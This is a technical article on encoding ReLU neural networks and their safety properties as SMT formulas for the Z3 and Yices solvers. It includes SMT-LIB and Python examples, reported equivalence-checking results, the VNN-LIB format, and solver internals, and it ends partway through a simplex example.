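# Z3 and Yices as Solvers for Neural Network Verification Queries

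## What a verification query asks and what an SMT solver answers

Z3 and Yices are general-purpose solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Given a logical formula about numbers or other data, an SMT solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Engineers use them mostly to look for errors in software and hardware. A trained neural network can also be written as a long formula, so an SMT solver can in principle answer a verification query, which is the question of whether any input in a given region makes the network break a stated property.

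### Networks and properties

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each node in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write this as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ holds the values of layer i, Wᵢ its weights and Bᵢ its biases. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Verification starts after training has set the weights and biases, so they are constants and only the inputs vary.

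*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses a wider definition, a graph of operations on real numbers, which also covers convolutional layers and other activation functions such as the S-shaped sigmoid.

Katz and colleagues' running example is small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden nodes with the values max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that adds the two, so y is the absolute value of x. (They describe the output as always equal to the input, which is right for the inputs between 0 and 1 that their example considers.)

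In neural network verification, a "property" is a statement of the form "whenever the input x satisfies P, the output f(x) satisfies Q". This is narrower than functional correctness, the ideal for ordinary software, which requires a proof that the program computes exactly the function it should. Albarghouthi calls functional correctness unrealistic for deep learning because people train networks for tasks that nobody can specify mathematically, such as recognising a cat. Even for these tasks, one can often write down properties that the network should satisfy.

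Many of the examples use the ACAS Xu networks, a family of 45 small ReLU networks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers built the networks as a prototype replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns five scores, one for each possible advisory, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The advisory with the lowest score is the best one.

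One property Katz and colleagues checked on these networks is that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Here P restricts the five inputs to certain ranges, and Q is the condition that "strong right" has the lowest score.

Local robustness has the same form. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives every input within δ of x the same label as x. Katz and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the input region a box around x.

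### Why testing cannot prove a property

The obvious way to check a property is to try many inputs. A failed test refutes the property, but passed tests cannot establish it, because the region contains infinitely many points and a network can misbehave between any two of them. Three ReLUs are enough for that:

g(x) = (1/ε) · [max(0, x − a) − 2·max(0, x − a − ε) + max(0, x − a − 2ε)]

This function is 0 everywhere except between a and a + 2ε, where it rises to 1 and falls back. Suppose a = 0.5002 and ε = 0.0002. A tester who tries every thousandth between 0 and 1 will get only zeros, since the spike lies between 0.500 and 0.501. A thousand random points would miss it about two times in three. A finer grid can catch this spike, but a narrower one could still fall between the grid points.

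Trained networks do not necessarily contain anything so contrived, but testing alone cannot rule it out. Earlier certification work on the ACAS Xu system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to prove that a network has no faulty behaviour. They raise a similar objection to a method that exhaustively checks a finite set of points in place of the region around an input. Its result holds only if the chosen points represent the region correctly.

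### Searching for a violation

An SMT solver works with the formula instead of with samples, but the property has to be turned around first. As stated it is a claim about all inputs, "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", whereas the solver looks for one set of values. The claim is false exactly when some x satisfies P while f(x) fails Q. So one gives the solver three things joined by "and":

P(x) ∧ y = f(x) ∧ ¬Q(y)

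These are the input condition, the network, and the negation of the output condition.

If the solver returns *unsat*, no values make the formula true, so the property holds for every input in the region. If it returns *sat*, it can also supply the values it found, and the value of x is a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

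The absolute-value network gives an example of each answer. Suppose the property is that y ≤ 1 whenever 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The query combines 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the network's constraints, and the negated condition y > 1, and the answer is unsat. If the property is instead that y < 0.5 on the same inputs, the negated condition is y ≥ 0.5 and the answer is sat, with x = 0.5 as a counterexample.

Negating the output condition can turn inequalities joined by "and" into inequalities joined by "or". In the ACAS Xu example, Q requires "strong right" to score lower than all four other advisories. Its negation requires at least one of the four to score as low as "strong right" or lower. SMT solvers accept such combinations directly.

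A series of queries can also measure how robust a network is at a given input. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five ACAS Xu inputs. At one of them, their own solver found a counterexample within a distance of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. The largest distance at which the network is robust there lies between these two values, and further queries could narrow the range.

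A solver may also return *unknown* or run out of time, and neither result shows whether the property holds. Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* mention a change that makes Z3 try a second solving method when the first returns *unknown*.

### Satisfiability and theories

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true. In the simplest case, the variables are Boolean (true or false). For example, "(a or b) and not a" is satisfied when a is false and b is true, but no assignment satisfies "a and not a". When a formula contains numbers, satisfiability depends on what the symbols mean. No real number satisfies x > 0 ∧ x + 1 = 0, but the unsigned 8-bit integer 255 does, because 255 + 1 wraps around to 0.

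A theory settles such questions. Formally, it consists of a set of symbols and a class of interpretations that give those symbols their meaning, and "satisfiability modulo theories" means satisfiability under those interpretations. Verification queries mainly need three theories, given here with the short names that solvers use. QF in these names stands for "quantifier-free", meaning that the formula contains no "for all" or "there exists".

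- Linear real arithmetic (QF_LRA) allows sums of real variables with constant coefficients: x + 2y ≤ 3 ∧ (x ≥ 2 ∨ y > 5).
- Bit-vector arithmetic (QF_BV) covers machine integers of fixed width, with wrap-around: x > 0 ∧ x + 1 = 0, for 8-bit x.
- Non-linear real arithmetic (QF_NRA) also lets variables multiply each other: x² + y² < 1 ∧ xy > 1, which is unsatisfiable because x² + y² is never less than 2xy.

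A ReLU network over the real numbers can be encoded in linear real arithmetic. Its weights are constants, so every weighted sum is linear, and each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. Bit-vectors suit quantised networks, which compute with small integers. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid cannot be expressed exactly in linear arithmetic.

### The two solvers

Z3 is a solver from Microsoft Research. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner presented it in *Z3* (2008) as new, freely available and already in use for software verification and analysis. Its source code was first released on 2 October 2012, so some references give 2012 as the year Z3 appeared. Z3 is under the permissive MIT License, according to Microsoft Research's *Z3 automated theorem prover*. The newest version is 5.4.1, of 11 November 2026, according to the Z3 Theorem Prover Project's Python package listing,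 *an efficient SMT solver library*. Version 5.0 came out in July 2026, so the older experiments on neural networks ran on version 4 or earlier.

Yices is slightly older than Z3. The research institute SRI International released the first version in 2006 and began a complete rewrite, Yices 2, the next year (Dutertre, *Yices 2.2*, 2014). "Yices" now normally means Yices 2, since SRI no longer maintains the original. According to SRI's *Release Notes*, it officially released Yices 2 in May 2012, published the source code in August 2014 and added support for non-linear real arithmetic in July 2015. The current version is 2.8.0, released on 17 November 2026. SRI moved to the BSD 3-Clause License with that version, which makes Yices about as permissively licensed as Z3. According to *SRI Yices 2*, the previous licence was version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes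 a program built on the code to release that program's source on the same terms.

Both solvers handle all three theories above and read SMT-LIB, the field's standard input language, so a user can write a query once and give it to either. The Z3 project lists floating-point numbers among its supported data types, but SRI's list for Yices does not include them. This difference matters for networks that run in ordinary computer arithmetic.

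### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness matters more for safety, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

Albarghouthi uses this distinction to divide the field into constraint-based and abstraction-based techniques. Constraint-based techniques, which include SMT solving, are also called complete verification. Abstraction-based techniques, which are described as approximate in the literature, run the network on a whole set of inputs at once and track an approximation of the values that can result.

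The absolute-value network shows how the approximation loses precision. If x ranges from −1 to 1, each hidden node takes values between 0 and 1. A method that records only those ranges can show that y, the sum of the two nodes, lies between 0 and 2, but this bound is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1. The method discards the fact that the two nodes are never both positive. An SMT solver keeps the equations, which imply that fact, so it can answer unsat to the query y > 1.

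### How hard the problem is

A complete solver always answers eventually, but it may take a very long time. Katz and colleagues show that deciding a query about a ReLU network is NP-complete, even when the input and output conditions are just lists of linear inequalities. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Every problem in NP reduces to each NP-complete problem, so a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

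Membership in NP is the easy half of the proof: given a candidate counterexample, run the network on it and look at the output. For the other half Katz and colleagues translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of n clauses, each of which names three Boolean variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one of the three true in every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of x is then 1 − x, and a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

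1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up its n clauses, and the output condition requires the sum to equal n. An input that meets the condition is a solution of the 3-SAT problem.

One gap remains, because the inputs of a network are real numbers and could take values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues try to exclude these values by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for some very small ε. As printed, this condition still allows x = 0.5, where the expression is 0. The theorem still holds, because a different condition does exclude them. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between, so requiring it to equal 0 leaves only the two Boolean values.

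In practice, this means users should expect any complete method to take exponential time on some networks, whether it is Z3, Yices or a program built only for neural networks. The worst case is probably even worse for quantised networks, because their verification problem is PSPACE-hard. A particular network may still be much easier than the worst case. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs 0, so there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Yet Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks, proved one property on 41 of the 45 networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total, where a case split is a guess about which state a ReLU is in. It ran out of time on the other four networks.

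Under the theorem, the two answers also differ in how easily they can be checked. A sat answer comes with a counterexample that one run of the network can confirm. An unsat answer proves the property, but no known kind of certificate for it is always short, and the solver may have to work through every case.

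## Writing a network and its property as a formula

In a verification query, the input condition P(x) and the negated output condition ¬Q(y) are usually short. Most of the work is in encoding the network, y = f(x), which requires translating a file of trained weights into a formula that Z3 or Yices can read.

### The encoding step by step

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) includes a network small enough to show the steps easily. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU nodes and two outputs, with randomly chosen weights.

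1. Each input becomes a real variable with a lower and an upper bound: 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.
2. Each hidden node gets a variable z for its weighted sum, with one equation: z₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.
3. Each hidden node gets a second variable h for its value after the activation function, with one constraint: h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂).
4. Each output gets an equation: y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2 and y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2.
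5. The negated property comes last. If the property is that the first output always exceeds the second, this is y₁ ≤ y₂.

The formula joins all of these constraints with "and". For a deeper network, the encoding repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer, using the h variables of one layer as the inputs of the next.

The answer in this example is unsat, which can be checked by hand. Subtracting the two output equations gives y₁ − y₂ = 3h₁ + h₂. On the given region, z₂ is at least 1, so h₂ is also at least 1 and y₁ is always larger than y₂.

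Albarghouthi writes a more general formula, with a separate equation for each connection between nodes, and points out that its length grows linearly with the number of nodes and connections. Every run of the network is a solution of the formula, so an unsat answer means that no violation exists. The converse also holds, so a sat answer gives a real counterexample. Both conclusions assume that the network computes with exact real numbers.

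### Ways to write a ReLU

Linear real arithmetic has no symbol for max(0, z), so step 3 needs some kind of condition. The shortest form uses an if-then-else operator, which SMT-LIB calls "ite":

h = ite(z ≥ 0, z, 0)

Eleftheriadis and colleagues write out the two linear cases as a disjunction instead:

(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ h = 0)

Albarghouthi uses a pair of implications, (z > 0 ⇒ h = z) ∧ (z ≤ 0 ⇒ h = 0). All three forms have the same solutions, but running times can differ because the form affects which conditions the solver branches on.

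Mixed-integer programming offers a fourth form. Mixed-integer solvers are optimisation programs that work with linear inequalities and can require some variables to be whole numbers. They have no "or", so the encoding simulates it with a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − a), h ≤ Ma

If a is 1, the second and third inequalities force h = z, and the first requires z to be non-negative. If a is 0, the first and last force h = 0, and the second requires z to be zero or negative.

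The constant M must be at least the largest value |z| can take. In the example above, z₁ ranges from −1 to 2, so M = 2 is enough for the first ReLU. With M = 1, the formula has no solution at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where z₁ = 2, even though the network produces an output there. If the property were violated only at that point, the solver would wrongly return unsat.

A very large M can cause errors in mixed-integer solvers, most of which use rounded arithmetic and accept a value such as a = 0.000001 as zero. If M is a million, h can then be 1 when it should be 0. Z3 and Yices avoid this error because they use exact arithmetic, but they have little need for the 0/1 form because they accept "or" directly. If a is an integer variable, the formula also requires a mixed theory of integers and reals instead of linear real arithmetic alone.

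Some ReLUs need no condition. In the example, z₂ lies between 1 and 4 on the whole input region, so the second ReLU is always active and its constraint is just h₂ = z₂. Albarghouthi suggests finding such ReLUs in advance with a fast abstraction-based method, or training the network so that most of its ReLUs keep a single phase. This can help a great deal because the disjunctions make the problem hard. Without them, a query whose input and output conditions are plain lists of inequalities can be solved in polynomial time.

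Encoding each ReLU as a disjunction can split a network with n ReLUs into as many as 2ⁿ sub-problems. Katz and colleagues report that this growth also occurs in practice, and they consider the encoding usable only for very small networks. Their solver, Reluplex, avoids the encoding by adding "h is the ReLU of z" to the theory as a built-in relation. The standard theory of linear real arithmetic, which Z3 and Yices implement, has no such relation.

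The same approach works for any activation function made of linear pieces, but not for smooth ones such as the sigmoid. Hard tanh, which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets values outside that range to the nearer endpoint, needs three cases instead of two.

### Fresh variables or one large term

The steps above introduce new variables for every neuron. The alternative is to substitute the expression for z₁ into the expression for h₁, substitute the result into the next layer, and continue until each output is one large expression in the inputs alone.

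Written out in full, such an expression becomes enormous. The if-then-else form of a ReLU contains its input z twice, once in the condition and once as a result, and z contains every neuron of the previous layer. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so each neuron after the first layer would contain 100 expressions from the layer before it. A single output would contain 50 × 100⁵ first-layer expressions, or about 500 billion.

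SMT-LIB addresses this with the "let" construct, which names a repeated expression. The current language reference (SMT-LIB, 2026) defines a "let" as equivalent to substituting the expression wherever the name occurs, so it shortens the text without changing its meaning. The definitions inside one "let" cannot refer to each other, so a network needs a nested "let" for each step from one layer to the next. Z3 similarly stores a repeated expression once in memory and refers to it from several places.

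Besides keeping the formula short, fresh variables let a user see what each neuron did on a counterexample, because their values appear in the solver's answer. A user can also attach known bounds to them, such as 1 ≤ z₂ ≤ 4. But many of them are optional. A user can drop every z and write the weighted sum directly inside the ReLU constraint, which halves the number of variables in the hidden layers.

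### Weights as exact fractions

The constants in a linear formula are rational numbers, or fractions of whole numbers. Trained weights are normally 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. Every finite floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of 2, so it is rational and can be written in the formula exactly.

Printing the weights as rounded decimals slightly changes the network that the formula describes. For example, the 32-bit floating-point number closest to 0.1 is exactly 13421773/134217728, or about 0.1000000015. Most software displays it as 0.1, which means exactly 1/10 in SMT-LIB's theory of real numbers. In Python, `as_integer_ratio()` returns a floating-point number's exact numerator and denominator, which a user can write in the formula as `(/ 13421773.0 134217728.0)`.

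According to the SMT-LIB reference, a decimal consists of digits, a point and more digits, with no sign or exponent. So a weight that Python prints as 1e-05 has to be written as 0.00001, and −0.5 as `(- 0.5)`. A token such as −34 is a legal variable name, not a number.

Writing the weights as exact fractions preserves their values but does not capture the rounding that occurs when the network runs, so the formula still describes an idealised version of the deployed program.

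### A complete query in SMT-LIB

The absolute-value network of Katz and colleagues is small enough to write out in full. Its two hidden values are h₁ and h₂, and the input region here is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)

(declare-const x  Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const y  Real)

; input region
(assert (>= x (- 1.0)))
(assert (<= x 1.0))

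; hidden layer
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= x 0.0) x 0.0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (>= (- x) 0.0) (- x) 0.0)))

; output
(assert (= y (+ h1 h2)))

; first query: can y exceed 1?
(push 1)
(assert (> y 1.0))
(check-sat)
(pop 1)

; second query: can y reach 0.5?
(push 1)
(assert (>= y 0.5))
(check-sat)
(get-value (x y))
(pop 1)
```

SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so `(+ h1 h2)` means h₁ + h₂. Each `assert` adds a constraint, and `check-sat` makes the solver decide whether all constraints so far can hold together. `push` marks a point and `pop` returns to it, so the second query can reuse the network without the constraint y > 1. Yices accepts these two commands only when the user starts it with `--incremental`.

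The first answer is unsat and the second is sat, for example with x = 0.5. A solver may return another value, such as −0.5 or 1, because any x with |x| ≥ 0.5 satisfies the formula.

Replacing the last condition with `(assert (distinct x y))` gives a third query, which can test Katz and colleagues' statement that the output always equals the input. The answer on this wider region is sat, because every negative x is a counterexample.

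### The same query in Python

Z3 also has a Python interface, which most people would find more convenient for a network they have just trained:

```python
from z3 import *

def relu(t):
    return If(t >= 0, t, 0)

x = Real('x')
y = relu(x) + relu(-x)

s = Solver()
s.add(-1 <= x, x <= 1)

s.push()
s.add(y > 1)
print(s.check())         # unsat
s.pop()

s.add(y >= Q(1, 2))
print(s.check())         # sat
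print(s.model()[x])      # for example 1/2
```

This version uses substitution, so `y` stands for one large expression and `x` is the solver's only variable. The version with fresh variables declares `h1` and `h2` with `Real` and adds `h1 == relu(x)` and `h2 == relu(-x)` to the solver. `Q(1, 2)` is the exact fraction 1/2.

Matrix multiplication in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, also works on arrays of Z3 expressions, so a few lines can encode a whole layer. The solver object's `to_smt2()` method outputs the constraints as SMT-LIB text, so a query built in Python can be given to Yices.

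### Formulas for four kinds of property

The encoding of the network stays the same whatever the property is. Only the input condition and the negated output condition change.

An **output threshold** property requires that an output y never exceed a limit t, for example that a controller never request more than a certain speed. To check it, we add its negation, y > t, to the formula. The first query on the absolute-value network checks a property of this type.

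**Local robustness.** For an input c with the label k, and a distance δ in the maximum norm (the largest change in any one coordinate), the query is

⋀ᵢ (cᵢ − δ ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + δ) ∧ y = f(x) ∧ ⋁_{j≠k} (yⱼ ≥ y_k)

The large "and" places each input coordinate in an interval, and the large "or" requires at least one other class to score as high as k. One can also send the solver a separate query for each other class, and the property holds if every query returns unsat.

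For a network that outputs quantities instead of labels, the last part becomes ⋁ⱼ |yⱼ − bⱼ| > ε, where b is the output at c and ε is the tolerance. Linear arithmetic has no absolute value either, but |u| > ε can be written as u > ε ∨ −u > ε, and |u| ≤ ε as u ≤ ε ∧ −u ≤ ε.

**Class A never scores best.** One of the ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues proved is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. A violation is an input in the region where A does score best:

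P(x) ∧ y = f(x) ∧ ⋀_{j≠A} (y_A ≥ yⱼ)

For ACAS Xu the inequalities are reversed, because the lowest score is the best. This output condition contains no "or", so apart from the ReLUs the query is a list of linear constraints.

The formula above counts a tie for first place as a violation. If the deployed program breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered class, an exact formula requires y_A > yⱼ for every class numbered before A and y_A ≥ yⱼ for every class after it.

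**Equivalence of two networks.** The formula contains both networks, with the same input variables but different names for everything else. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define several degrees of agreement between networks f and f′ with outputs y and y′:

- Strict equivalence requires identical outputs, so the query adds ⋁ⱼ yⱼ ≠ y′ⱼ.
- Approximate equivalence requires the outputs to differ by less than ε. In the maximum norm the query adds ⋁ⱼ |yⱼ − y′ⱼ| ≥ ε. In the L₁ norm, which sums the differences over all outputs, it adds Σⱼ |yⱼ − y′ⱼ| ≥ ε.
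- Argmax equivalence requires both networks to choose the same class. The query adds a disjunction over all pairs of different classes i and i′, where f chooses i and f′ chooses i′. For ten classes this makes 90 pairs.

The ordinary Euclidean distance involves squares, which linear arithmetic cannot express, and Eleftheriadis and colleagues leave it out of their implementation.

### How far Z3 gets with equivalence

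Equivalence matters when a company wants to replace a network, for example with a smaller version that fits on a device or a version retrained to resist attacks. Checking equivalence is hard for a solver because the formula contains both networks. Eleftheriadis and colleagues tested Z3 on equivalence queries on a laptop with a four-core processor and 12 GB of memory.

The first experiments compared networks with identical copies of themselves, and Z3 correctly returned unsat every time. For the largest network, which had 5.6 million parameters, Z3 took 24 to 26 minutes, depending on the kind of equivalence. These times are weak evidence of how Z3 would perform on real cases, because a solver may be able to match two identical halves of a formula without examining a single ReLU.

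A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers compared a network with 7,960 parameters to a copy in which they had randomly changed one weight. Z3 proved within 30 seconds that the outputs stay close, but it could not determine within ten minutes whether the two networks always choose the same class. When the researchers changed two weights, Z3 settled neither question within ten minutes.

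The main experiments compared networks of different shapes, again with a ten-minute limit. In the first set, the networks learned to detect three or more consecutive ones in a ten-bit string. One network in each pair had one hidden layer and the other had two. Z3 refuted strict equivalence for all eight pairs in about a second or less, as expected for networks trained separately. In the other results below, "proved" means unsat and "refuted" means sat.

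| Hidden nodes | Parameters | L₁ difference at most 5 | Maximum difference at most 10 | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5+5 | 132 and 97 | proved, 35 s | proved, 48 s | refuted, 0.23 s |
| 20 and 10+10 | 262 and 242 | refuted, 0.20 s | proved, 157 s | refuted, 0.4 s |
| 35 and 15+15 | 457 and 437 | proved, 385 s | proved, 531 s | proved, 182 s |
| 50 and 20+20 | 652 and 682 | refuted, 245 s | timeout | refuted, 86 s |
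| 100 and 30+30 | 1,302 and 1,322 | timeout | out of memory | refuted, 240 s |
| 150 and 40+40 | 1,952 and 2,162 | timeout | out of memory | refuted, 450 s |
| 200 and 50+50 | 2,602 and 3,202 | timeout | out of memory | timeout |
| 300 and 60+60 | 3,902 and 4,442 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Z3 proved nothing about any pair with more than about 450 parameters per network. The tolerances were also large, because nothing in these networks keeps the two sets of outputs on the same scale. If only bit strings count as inputs, there are just 1,024 of them, so running both networks on every string would answer the question almost immediately.

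The second set used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks in the largest pair had 159,010 and 199,210 parameters, and Z3 still solved all four queries about them, taking 45 seconds for strict equivalence and about two minutes for each of the others. Every run in this set returned sat, except one that ran out of memory. Finding one input on which two networks disagree is much easier than proving that none exists. The formula also allows any combination of pixel values, so a counterexample may look like random noise, where the networks don't need to agree.

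The third set, which is closer to an engineering task, compared versions of a network that steers a car within its lane, taken after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. Z3 found in about two seconds that the versions are not identical. It reached the time limit for all three pairs on the more useful question of whether their steering outputs ever differ by more than 0.5.

An encoding with fewer variables might improve these results somewhat. The 7,960-parameter network has only 10 hidden nodes and 10 outputs. With one z and one h per hidden node, comparing two copies needs 844 variables, of which 784 are pixels. Eleftheriadis and colleagues report 32,424, about two per weight for each copy, so their program probably names intermediate products as well. They list removing internal variables as future work, but this would not remove the disjunctions, which are the main source of difficulty.

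### VNN-LIB

Developers of dedicated verifiers usually exchange queries in VNN-LIB, a format for properties of neural networks, and ONNX, a common file format for the networks, rather than as complete SMT-LIB formulas. The main difference, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), is that an SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem, whereas a VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate file. A verifier can therefore work on the same file that the finished product uses, without a second description of the network.

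According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the first version of VNN-LIB was a subset of SMT-LIB. Variables starting with X stood for inputs, variables starting with Y stood for outputs, and the rest was ordinary assertions. The format had no precise grammar, so verifiers accepted slightly different dialects. It could also describe only one network with one input and one output.

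Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the second version in December 2025. It keeps SMT-LIB's style of assertions but adds declarations for networks. The first query on the absolute-value network looks like this, after an opening line that states the version:

```
(declare-network absnet
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
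(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The ReLUs are missing because they are in the ONNX file. This text is also no longer valid SMT-LIB, which has no square-bracket indexing or signed number literals. Using Z3 or Yices on a VNN-LIB 2.0 query requires translating the assertions into SMT-LIB and writing out the network from the ONNX file by the steps above.

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, just as an SMT-LIB query does, so sat and unsat keep their meaning.

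The declarations use the type "real", but a query can instead name the number type that the network uses when it runs, such as 32-bit floating point. Roy and colleagues explain that "real" explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the result may then be wrong for the rounded computation. An encoding in linear real arithmetic always makes this simplification.

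Version 2.0 can also express equivalence queries directly, since one file can declare several networks. The file can mark two of them as copies of the same network, or as networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A verifier can then reuse what it derives about one network when analyzing the other.

In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and a few in the second track had only that version. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifiers could handle most of these files and used version 1.0 when they did not support a construct. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

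## How Z3 and Yices decide the formula

The formula for a ReLU network combines logical choices (each ReLU is active or inactive) with linear inequalities. In Z3 and Yices, a Boolean engine chooses which inequalities to assume, and a separate theory solver checks whether they can all hold together. This architecture is called CDCL(T), or DPLL(T) in older papers. CDCL stands for conflict-driven clause learning, the method the Boolean engine uses, and T stands for the theory, which here is linear real arithmetic.

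### The CDCL(T) loop

The solver starts by giving each equation or inequality that may or may not hold a Boolean variable. The query "can y exceed 1?" on the absolute-value network, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, needs six of them:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | x ≥ 0 (the first ReLU is active) |
| b | x ≤ 0 (the second ReLU is active) |
| c | h₁ = x |
| d | h₁ = 0 |
| e | h₂ = −x |
| f | h₂ = 0 |

The two ReLUs then become four clauses, which are conditions joined by "or":

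(¬a ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ d) ∧ (¬b ∨ e) ∧ (b ∨ f)

The first clause means that h₁ = x if x ≥ 0, and the second means that h₁ = 0 if x < 0. The other two clauses define the second ReLU in the same way. The remaining constraints (−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = h₁ + h₂ and y > 1) apply in every case.

The solver then repeats these steps:

1. **Propagate.** If all conditions in a clause but one are false, the last one must be true.
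2. **Check.** The theory solver tests whether the inequalities assumed so far have a common solution.
3. **Decide.** If they do and some variables still have no value, the Boolean engine picks one and guesses its value.
4. **Learn.** If they do not, the theory solver returns a subset of them that cannot hold together. The engine traces this conflict back to the assignments that caused it and adds a new clause that rules them out.
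5. **Backtrack.** The engine undoes decisions until the new clause forces a value, and continues from step 1.

The answer is sat when every variable has a value and the theory solver accepts the result. It is unsat when a conflict does not depend on any decision. Because the theory solver also checks incomplete assignments, one conflict can rule out many phase combinations before the engine reaches them.

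A theory solver can also report consequences of the engine's assumptions, so the engine doesn't have to guess them. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, gives the example of a formula that requires x + y < 0. Once the engine assumes x > 0, the arithmetic solver can derive that y > 0 is false, so the engine never tries x > 0 and y > 0 together.

### Checking inequalities with simplex

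The theory solver receives a list of linear conditions with no "or". Both Z3 and Yices check it with a version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm from linear programming. While at SRI, Dutertre and de Moura designed this version for SMT solvers (*A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, 2006). De Moura later co-wrote *Z3*.

Their method gives a name to every sum that appears in an inequality, so that each inequality becomes a bound on a single variable. The task is then to find values that satisfy

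Ax = 0 and lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i

where the matrix A contains the equations, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds. For the absolute-value network the equations are:

- y = h₁ + h₂
- s₁ = h₁ − x
- s₂ = h₂ + x

The new variables s₁ and s₂ are called slack variables. The condition h₁ = x becomes the bound s₁ = 0, and h₂ = −x becomes s₂ = 0. The solver sets the bounds x ≥ 0 and s₁ = 0 to assume that the first ReLU is active, or x < 0 and h₁ = 0 to assume that it is inactive. The equations stay the same in every case.

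This list of equations is the tableau. The variables on the left are *basic* and those on the right are *nonbasic*. Every variable has a current value, initially 0. The solver always keeps the nonbasic variables within their bounds and calculates the basic ones from the equations, so only basic variables can violate their bounds. The check works as follows:

1. Find a basic variable that is outside its bounds. If there is none, the current values are a solution.
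2. In that variable's row, look for a nonbasic variable that can move in the direction needed to repair the violation without breaking its own bounds.
3. If there is one, swap the two variables. This is a pivot: solve the row for the nonbasic variable, substitute the result into the other rows, and set the repaired variable to the bound it violated. Then return to step 1.
4. If there is none, the bounds contradict each other.

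When several variables qualify, the solver picks the first one in a fixed order. This rule, known as Bland's rule, prevents the procedure from repeating the same steps forever.

To handle strict inequalities, Dutertre and de Moura replace y > 1 with y ≥ 1 + δ, where δ is an unspecified, very small positive number. The solver stores values such as 1 + 2δ as pairs and compares the parts without δ first. If it finds a solution, it can always choose a fraction for δ small enough to satisfy the original inequalities.

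Suppose the engine has assumed that the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. The relevant bounds are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, s₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 and y ≥ 1 + δ. The assumption x > 0 also applies, but it does not affect the result. All variables start at 0.

1. The value of y is too low. In the row y = h₁ + h₂, the variable h₁ has no bounds and can rise. The pivot gives h₁ = y − h₂ and s₁ = y − h₂ − x. Now y, h₁ and s₁ are all 1 + δ.
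2. The value of s₁ should be 0. Raising x lowers it, so the next pivot gives x = y − h₂ − s₁. Now s₁ is 0 and x is 1 + δ.
3. The value of x is above its limit of 1. Lowering it would require lowering y or raising h₂ or s₁. But y is already at its lower bound, and h₂ and s₁ are at their upper bounds, so there is a conflict.

The row where the procedure got stuck also explains the conflict. It involves only the lower bound on y and the upper bounds on h₂, s₁ and x:

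- −y < −1
- h₂ ≤ 0
- h₁ − x ≤ 0
- x ≤ 1

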